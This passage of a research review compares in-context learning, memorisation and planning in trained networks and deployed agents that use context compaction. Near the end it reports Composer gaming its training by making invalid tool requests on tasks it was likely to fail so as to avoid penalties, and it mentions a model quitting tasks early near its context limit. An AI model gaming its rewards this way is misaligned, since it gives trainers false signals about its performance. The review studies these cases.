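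With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools they moved towards the general learner. To find out where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more examples of each task without adding tasks. The extra examples made a network more like the memoriser when the pool was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like the general learner when it was above. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

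Even above the threshold, the memoriser would have scored better in training, because the pool was still finite. In the standard run, a network trained on 32,768 tasks saw each one about 3,900 times, yet it learned a method that also worked for tasks outside the pool. Training therefore produced a more general learner than the one that would have scored best, whereas Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks showed that training can fail to produce a learner even when learning is the best strategy.

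The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. A penalty on large weights lowered it, though the networks also became less accurate. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised it, presumably because a larger network has more room to memorise. Making answers harder to store seems to favour learning them on the spot, which is the closest parallel in these experiments to the effect of a small genome in the argument from animals.

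The lifetime again corresponds to the context window, and the networks learned but did not plan. The result also provides a way to measure the difference between recognising a familiar situation and learning a new one. Below the threshold, a network uses its context window mainly to identify a task from its training.

### Answers that change during training

In 2025, Ku and colleagues tested the effect of change more directly. They used the Omniglot characters again and gave each one a hidden label, 0 or 1, which could flip between weight updates. Each context window contained two labelled characters and a third drawing that always matched one of them, and the network had to predict the third drawing's label. The researchers controlled how likely the label in the window was to be correct. To find out whether a network relied on the window or on its weights, they gave it windows whose labels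 came from a different, randomly chosen set.

Their results support the earlier findings about stability and reliable examples, and add a timescale. When labels had at least a 2.5% chance of flipping at each update, and so lasted 40 updates or fewer on average, the reliability of the examples was the main influence on whether a network copied. The order in which networks learned the strategies depended on how hard each was to learn. With 1,623 characters, copying is easier than storing all the labels, and networks copied first. In another task, networks saw ten points on a wave and had to predict another point. Storing one typical wave is easy, but working out a new wave from its points is hard. At medium stability, those networks relied on their weights first and learned to use the window later.

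To test this explanation, the researchers made recall easier. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Each label lasted 2,000 updates on average, and the examples were correct 95% of the time. The networks now relied on their weights first, then switched to copying.

This experiment resembles the maze that changes slowly during a training run. In the maze, gradient descent might keep memorising the current layout even if exploring did better in the long run. In this experiment, training found the flexible strategy. But the labels flipped independently, so with 100 characters one label changed about every 20 updates, and some memorised answers were always out of date. If a maze stays fixed for 5,000 updates and then changes all at once, a memorised layout stays correct until the change. How changes are spread over training may therefore matter as much as how often each fact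 changes.

### Learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some networks moved from copying towards recall as training continued. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a set-up that had strongly encouraged learning from context, but trained the networks for up to 50 million updates instead of 500,000. The ability to learn from context appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training score kept improving. Every sequence contained a matching example, so the networks could have kept copying.

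Stephens's rule was therefore more accurate at the end of training than in the middle. Ku and colleagues compare the change to genetic assimilation in biology, in which a response to the environment becomes hereditary. In Conrad Waddington's experiments, a heat shock during development caused some fruit flies to grow wings without the usual cross-veins. Waddington bred the flies that responded this way, and eventually their descendants grew such wings without the shock.

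Raventós and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in their smaller networks. Below the threshold, a network first came closer to the general learner and then moved away from it towards the memoriser. The time before the reversal grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. Above the threshold, no reversal appeared even when the researchers trained the networks four times as long. It is unknown whether one would have appeared with still more training.

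Several changes slowed the fading in the character experiments. One was using more characters. With the total fixed at 256,000 drawings, a network kept its ability better with 20 drawings each of 12,800 characters than with 160 each of 1,600. A moderate skew in how common the characters were also helped, as did widening the network, but adding layers made no consistent difference. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading altogether, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks.

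The penalty helped when Singh and colleagues applied it to the parts of the network that probably store facts, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers, which relate items in the window to one another. They took this as early evidence that the cause was competition between the two strategies for space inside the network.

The labels were stable, gradient descent gradually stored them, and the networks became worse at learning new ones. But a later experiment showed that the networks had not simply replaced learning with knowledge, so the result supports Byrnes's argument less directly than it seems to. He argues that a network with enough knowledge is under little pressure to learn.

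### What replaces learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer network. They trained it on 12,800 characters and showed it two labelled examples before each question. They used four tests to separate how well it could copy labels from the examples and how well it could recall labels stored in its weights.

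| What the window contains | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| A matching character, with a new label | Copying from the example |
| Neither the character nor its usual label | Recall from the weights alone |
| The correct label, but next to a different character | Recall with the answer in view |
| Two familiar characters with their labels swapped | Which strategy is stronger |

At the end of training, the network answered 98.7% of questions correctly when the right label was somewhere in the window, even if it was next to the wrong character. Without the label in view, it did barely better than chance, so it could recognize the right label but mostly couldn't produce it unaided. A mixture of recall and attention to the window had replaced the fading ability, so the 2023 account, in which the network came to rely on knowledge in its weights, was too simple.

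Both strategies also used the second layer to find a label in the window and copy it to the output. While the network was learning from context, the first layer connected each label to the character before it. Later this layer attended to the label itself instead, which let the network match the label to what it had learned about the character.

Because of this overlap, knowledge could help learning as well as compete with it. The researchers trained a new network on data in which the labels changed with every window, so only copying would work. It made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the normal training, it learned to copy quickly. In a further experiment, they used second layers from a network trained only on the mixed strategy. Layers from the middle of that training helped, but layers from the beginning or end did not.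 When they moved a network that had fully learned the mixed strategy to data that allowed either copying or the mixed strategy, it never began to copy.

Byrnes's argument therefore fits late training better than early training. A complete store of answers prevented the ability to learn from appearing, although a partial store provided some of the parts that ability needed.

A simplified equation in the same study shows why copying can appear first and still lose. Leaving out some detail, the training error is

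(*C* + μ) × *K* + α*R*

where *C* is the error of the copying strategy, *K* is the error of the mixed strategy, and *R* measures how much both are present at once. Training tends to make the total as small as possible. Copying is quicker to learn, so *C* falls first. If μ is above zero, however, perfect copying still leaves some error, and only a perfect mixed strategy removes it. The term α*R* then pushes copying out. If μ is zero, either strategy is good enough, and the quicker one remains.

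The equation suggested that learning from context could be preserved by making copying as accurate as the rival strategy. Normally, the matching example was a different drawing of the same character, so the network could fail to recognise it. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, although the labels were as stable as before. Stable facts therefore need not remove the advantage of learning from context. They probably did so in the normal setup because copying an answer from context was slightly less reliable than recalling it from the weights.

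This may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Ku and colleagues, whose networks kept copying from perfectly reliable examples even when the labels never changed. Those networks trained on 6.4 million windows. In the 2025 experiment by Singh and colleagues, copying and the mixed strategy coexisted until about 20 million windows, so Ku and colleagues' runs may have been too short for copying to fade. The networks and tasks differ too much for this comparison to settle the question.

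It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. The 2023 study found the same fading when the inputs came from a language model's internal representations of words, but the task was still to match items to labels. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, first analysed a simple model in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the context, and identified conditions under which learning from context emerges and later disappears. They then gave a large language model additional training on different sets of prompts and found similar behaviour. In ordinary training, the many rare words in language should slow the fading, which may be why researchers had not reported it in large models by 2023.

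### New puzzles in full view

Copying a label shows that a network can learn within a life, but not that it plans. The clearest experiments on planning vary what a network meets from one episode to the next. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without giving them a simulator or a search procedure. Each episode was one puzzle. Because the whole layout was visible from the first move and the rules never changed, the network only had to work out where its moves would lead in a new arrangement of walls, boxes and targets.

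After a billion steps of practice, their best network solved 99% of puzzles that were absent from training. In the same tests, a network built to simulate moves solved 84%, and two others designed for planning solved 56% and 57%. But a plain image-processing network solved 92%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

The researchers also looked for other behaviour they would expect from a planner. They made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before the first move. This raised success on puzzles of medium difficulty by about 5%, although the networks received no new information while they waited. When puzzles had seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the best network's success fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller network.

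In the experiment closest to the predictions about lifetimes, Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 puzzles. With 10,000, the smaller network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on those it had practised, which suggests a good deal of memorisation. The gap was only 6.5 points for the larger network, so limited variety did not stop it from finding a fairly general method.

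Networks trained on 1,000 puzzles solved fewer even of the puzzles they had practised. The researchers suspect that a large collection helps because it contains enough easy puzzles to help a network early in training progress to harder ones. Variety may therefore favour a general method both by making memorised solutions useless and by making the task easier to learn. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also measured only how many puzzles the networks solved, so it doesn't show whether networks trained on fewer puzzles had fewer internal plans.

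Even in the largest set, puzzles repeated during training. An episode lasted at most 120 steps, so a billion steps contained at least 8.3 million episodes, an average of at least nine for each of the 900,000 puzzles. The tests on unseen puzzles rule out the explanation that the network memorized complete solutions.

### From plans to search

A network could show all this behaviour by following complicated rules of thumb rather than planning. Bush and colleagues therefore required evidence that a network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their probes had already identified activity that represented future moves, and they then tried to steer the network by changing that activity.

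In one set of tests, the researchers built puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path, which the network usually took, or a long one. They added the pattern that meant "the player will never step here" to the network's activity for squares on the short path. At the start of the long path, they added a pattern for the required direction. The network then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90 to 99% of tests, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. When the researchers tried to make the network push a box along a longer route, they succeeded in 56 to 81% of tests, compared with 4 to 32% for random changes.

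The researchers also examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more clearly its activity represented future moves, the more it gained from extra computing time. They found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one unusual design. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

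*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test of a similar network. The researchers changed the direction the network represented at one square in difficult puzzles, rather than along a whole route in puzzles made for the purpose. Changing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases. Changing the player's direction worked in only 7%, far less often than Bush and colleagues' changes to the player's route. This may be because the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out the player's steps from that. It may also be because activity at other squares still represented the original plan. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

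This network also used its moves to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle before a push it could not undo, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers added an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, waiting replaced some of the walking. The extra planning time therefore probably gained the network more reward than the extra steps lost, and training had taught it to make that trade.

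The same study distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several possible plans, predicts how good each would be and chooses the best. The researchers found clear evidence of plans, and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They did not find that the network represented several plans at once or assigned a value to each. They had little confidence in this result, because the network may evaluate plans in a way their probes could not detect.

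The distinction matters for the argument from animals because a planner compares the outcomes of several options. When the network in Bush and colleagues' examples abandons a blocked route and forms another, it seems to evaluate its plans, but it might do so by repeatedly repairing a single plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) partly reverse-engineers the network and identifies part of a learned model of how moves change the board, as well as a form of backtracking. Both are components of search, which strengthens the case that this network is a mesa-optimizer.

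If an episode corresponds to a lifetime, Sokoban fits the prediction that training can favour planning when each lifetime brings a new, fully visible problem. It doesn't fit the original claim about variability within a lifetime, because the layout and rules stay fixed until the reset and only the player and boxes move. The Sokoban networks planned without learning from one part of an episode how the world worked in another, which they had no need to do. The networks that copied labels did learn in this way, but they didn't plan.

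### Several attempts at one task

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, with human players on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Each player could attempt a task several times. AdA's weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it could improve only by carrying information from one attempt to the next in its memory.

The median score on the final attempt rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the people. On most tasks both improved, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts. The researchers rescaled the scores to allow for consistent differences between the agent and human players, so the comparison measures how quickly each improved more than how skilled each was.

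The lifetime in this experiment is the whole series of attempts, as it was for the mazes in *RL²*. The rising scores are good evidence of learning over a fairly long lifetime, but they don't show whether AdA planned. An agent can do better on its second attempt because it predicts the results of several actions, or because it remembers what worked the first time.

More recent work on in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards while its weights stay fixed, gives reason for caution. Fang and Rajan's transformer learned new mazes but did not appear to compare routes. Jensen and colleagues' network learned and planned, but its ability to imagine moves was built in. A network that acquired both abilities through training would support the argument from animals much more strongly. To look for one, researchers could hide part of a Sokoban-like puzzle, let a network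 discover the hidden part over several attempts, and then search its activity for plans that use what it found.

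## Deployed agents whose memory outlasts a context window

In the experiments on mazes, puzzles and labelled characters, researchers chose when a network's memory would reset. A long job can fill an AI agent's context window before the work is done, so companies that run these agents carry part of the old window into a new one to continue the work, much as the *RL²* network kept its memory state from one episode to the next.

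### How an agent continues after its window fills up

The usual method is *compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the model summarizes the older part of the conversation, and the summary then replaces that part. Recent messages can stay word for word. Compaction keeps a long task within the window. It also keeps the text in the window short, which helps because a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows. Developers can also delete old material by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how to clear the model's earlier reasoning and the results of earlier tool use, such as the text of files the agent has read.

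Deleting something from the context window does less harm if a copy exists elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the standard methods involve "irreversible decisions" about what to keep, and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted service therefore keeps a complete log of each session outside the window, where the agent can look up earlier events. The log is more like a diary than a memory, because an old event affects what the agent does only if the agent looks it up.

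An agent can also leave notes for a later session. The conference organiser AI Engineer describes a pattern from Anthropic for large requests, such as building a web browser. An initial step turns the request into a list of features, a progress file and a code repository, and marks which features pass their tests. A new session starts with an empty context window but can read these files and continue.

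Notes can outlast the job as well. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that agents at the retailer Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors by learning from earlier sessions. This is one customer's figure in a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how much memory helps in general. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies the stored memories. These memories outlast the sessions that produced them, as human culture outlasts individual lives in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

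Some systems divide a job among several agents. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a chief agent can hire up to eight specialists, and each agent compacts its own context. The reward is collective, so the organisation succeeds or fails as a whole, even though its agents have separate memories. An ant colony has the same structure, in that workers learn and die individually while selection acts mostly on how well the colony reproduces.

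### Whether the reward covers one window or the whole chain

Compaction affects what an agent can remember, but what training favours depends on which later results count towards the reward for an earlier action, as in a maze that stays the same for several episodes. Suppose a coding agent has two bugs to fix, one in each of two windows, and can spend the end of the first window writing careful notes. The notes take time, so they lower its chance of fixing the first bug from 60% to 55%, but they raise its chance of fixing the second from 30% to 50%. If the trainers reward each window only for its own bug, training discourages the notes because they lower the first window's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Training encourages them if the first window is also rewarded for the second bug, because the notes then bring a net gain of 15 points.

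The same applies to planning. An agent that chooses a database design in its first window may not run into trouble with it until the fourth. Predicting that trouble takes effort, and training can directly favour the effort only if the result in the fourth window affects the weight updates for the first. If credit doesn't pass between windows, training directly favours foresight only about problems that arise within the same window.

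Some developers now reward the whole chain of context windows. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. When the context reaches a set length, Composer summarises it and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Compared with using a carefully written summarising prompt, this training halved the errors that summarising caused and shortened the summaries from more than 5,000 tokens to about 1,000.

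In one test, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, and compressed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. It noted in the summary that the simulator numbered its system calls differently from ordinary Linux, so the standard libraries would not work. It also listed what was still broken and what to try next. Composer thus kept what it had learned about its environment after the context window was gone, without a weight update.

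*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on chains with training on single windows. It tested two models on 200 software problems and allowed up to three compactions per problem.

| Training | Smaller model, problems solved with compaction | Larger model, problems solved with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Rewarded within single windows | 48.2% | 62.5% |
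| Rewarded across the chain, except for the summaries | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Rewarded across the chain, including the summaries | 56.0% | 66.4% |

Training on single windows raised the smaller model's score within one window from 47.3% to 52.5%, but the improvement disappeared when the model had to continue from summaries. The larger model kept some of its improvement. Training within a window can therefore help beyond it, as a by-product, but training on the chain helped both models more. The summaries also mattered. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote them, the agent's success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They have since used their method to train GLM-5.2, a large model with open weights.

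A reward shared over a long chain applies to many actions that had little to do with the result. *Traverse* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, therefore applies the reward only to the last window. If an agent lets a window overflow without saving its findings, the attempt ends with a penalty, so training still favours saving something. However, good choices in earlier windows get no direct credit. *ReSum* (2025) instead shares the final result across all windows, although, according to Li and colleagues, it does not train the model that writes the summaries. *AutoCompact* (2026) shares the reward most widely, using one reward for the work, the summary and the decision about when to summarise.

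Researchers also disagree about whether summaries need a separate reward. Li and colleagues decided against one because a hand-designed measure of quality may miss details that turn out to be useful. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the final reward supervises summaries only indirectly, and adds a signal that evaluates each compaction directly. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes existing joint training methods as immature, with training that is hard to start and generalises poorly.

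In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of credit that crosses a boundary, using much smaller networks. Their network has exact access to its most recent steps, up to 32 of them, and carries a short summary of everything earlier, stored as numbers rather than text and rewritten every 32 steps. In one task, the network was shown 104 cards and had to report how many of a given category had appeared. It was right 98.9% of the time when later errors could change how it wrote earlier summaries, and 91.4% of the time when the researchers cut that connection at each boundary. With no summary, it was right 68.0% of the time.

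Cutting the connection removed only about a quarter of the benefit of having a summary. A network can therefore pass on useful information without direct credit for doing so, though less reliably. Counting cards takes memory rather than planning, so the effect on planning could be much larger or smaller.

The largest companies disclose less about their rewards. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction, but does not explain how OpenAI assigned the reward. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Lange and Sprekeler's maze agents similarly settled for a small nearby reward when little time remained. Sonnet 4.5 could have learned this behavior if rewards in training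 usually stopped at the end of the context window, but Anthropic does not give the cause.

### Agents whose weights change during use

In all of these systems, the weights stay fixed while the agent works, but developers can also keep training a model after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions a day. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

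Here the outer loop continues after release. The updates go to everyone, so a programmer who explains an odd file format to Composer at noon will not have a model that has learned it by evening. Each version starts from the previous one, so the training run has no clear end and nothing resembling death. The rewards mostly cover short interactions, with feedback arriving within an hour, so this training favours good behaviour over a much shorter span than the chains of windows do. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks.

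*Continual learning* means learning from new data as it arrives without losing old abilities, which weight updates for a new task tend to damage. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested methods for preventing this loss on five years of data from the manufacturer Bosch, during which 25 product configurations entered production. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. The models were narrow and made only one kind of prediction, so the result is weak evidence about whether a general agent could learn a new job every week without forgetting the old ones.

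*Test-time training* updates a network's weights during a task. Before answering a puzzle, for instance, a network may train briefly on variations of the worked examples supplied with the puzzle. The weights then usually return to their earlier values. An animal's lifetime here corresponds to one task, and gradient descent belongs to the inner loop, as in the gradient-based meta-learning that Hoppmann and Scholz describe. Test-time training is still mainly experimental. The compaction that Anthropic and OpenAI document for their commercial agents carries information forward in the input and does not change the weights.

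| Arrangement | What disappears | What persists | What the reward covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction in Composer and *CompactionRL* | Older messages | The summary and some recent context | The whole chain, including summaries |
| Compaction in *Traverse* | Older messages | Whatever the agent saved | The final result, applied only to the last window |
| Compaction in GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | Older messages | A compacted context | Training spans several windows, but OpenAI has not explained how it assigns the reward |
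| Memory files in Claude Managed Agents | The contents of the window | Files and a session log | Not stated in the product documentation |
| An organisation of agents in *Avalon-M1* | Each agent's older context | Each agent's summary and a recoverable record | The organisation's collective result |
| Composer's updates from real use | The individual conversation | Weight changes shared by all users | Mostly short interactions |
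| Test-time training | Usually the weight changes, after the task | The original weights | Depends on the experiment |

### Byrnes's expectation after five years

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes wrote that GPT-3 could not expand its knowledge open-endedly without further weight updates, "if for no other reason than the finite context window". He doubted that such models would lead to human-level AI, but expected any that did to rely on weight updates while they worked.

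The context window has turned out to limit agents much less than that. By November 2025, OpenAI had observed GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max working on single tasks for more than 24 hours, over millions of tokens. Commercial agents now do long jobs by passing text or other compacted input from one window to the next. Composer's discovery about the Doom simulator is a small example of what such an agent can learn and keep. Cursor does update weights from use, but it does so in a five-hour cycle for all users at once, which is far from the continuous, individual learning that Byrnes had in mind.

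He had better grounds for doubting that a growing pile of notes would help. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained several kinds of network to repeatedly find a hidden key and door in a dark room for 500 steps, then fixed their weights and let them continue for 4,000 steps. The network that rewrote its short summary opened about 29 doors in the first 500 steps and 46 in the last 500. One that kept adding summaries without discarding any fell from about 30 doors to 11. This decline may be partly due to its memory growing longer than any it met in training. But the experiment suggests that piling up notes can be harmful, and that a network can learn to avoid the problem by revising what it keeps, without changing its weights.

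The better network still had trouble when the world changed during its lifetime. When the researchers moved the key and door every 500 steps without resetting the memory, the network recovered in only about a third of the new rooms. During training, each room had stayed the same until the memory reset.

Byrnes later restated his view using the example of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper. They come out with more and better knowledge, without any new data. He thought learning in the weights could achieve things that learning in a context window could not, just as no ten-minute lecture could give a beginner a deep understanding of chemistry. Another participant in the discussion replied that developers can usually move what a model has worked out into its weights afterwards by training the model on it.

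An agent that works for a day has much more than ten minutes, and it can write down intermediate results and build on them, as the mathematicians do. His comparison therefore favours weights less than it seemed to. But the mathematicians also get better at mathematics, and a file of results might leave an agent's skill unchanged. Published tests of long-running agents mostly measure whether they finish a task, and don't show whether an agent on its hundredth context window understands a subject more deeply than a new agent given the same notes.

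Byrnes was therefore wrong to see the context window as a barrier. He expected that developers would have to update weights in the middle of a task, but agents now do long jobs without needing such updates. It is still unknown whether an agent's knowledge can grow without limit while its weights stay fixed.

### What long work reveals about planning

A day of competent work shows that an agent can stay on course, but it could do so in several ways. A list of features with a test for each one breaks a large job into small steps, and an agent that always takes the next unfinished item needs little foresight. The people who designed the routine may have done part of the planning. A model may also have learned from many similar jobs what good notes look like, and write "next steps" at the end of a summary out of habit, though the list would still guide its work in the next context window.

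Composer has also shown behaviour that looks like foresight but may not be. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It might have predicted the failure and compared its options, or it might equally have learned that invalid requests lead to better results on certain kinds of task, which requires no search.

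An agent's written record helps observers only if they can read it. Composer's summaries are in plain language, but OpenAI, according to its documentation, carries state between windows in an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Even a readable plan shows only what the model wrote, whereas Bush and colleagues' evidence of plans in Sokoban came from the network's internal activity. Outsiders usually have neither a commercial agent's weights nor a full account of its training, so they cannot tell whether rewarding it over many windows taught it to plan, to take good notes or some of each.
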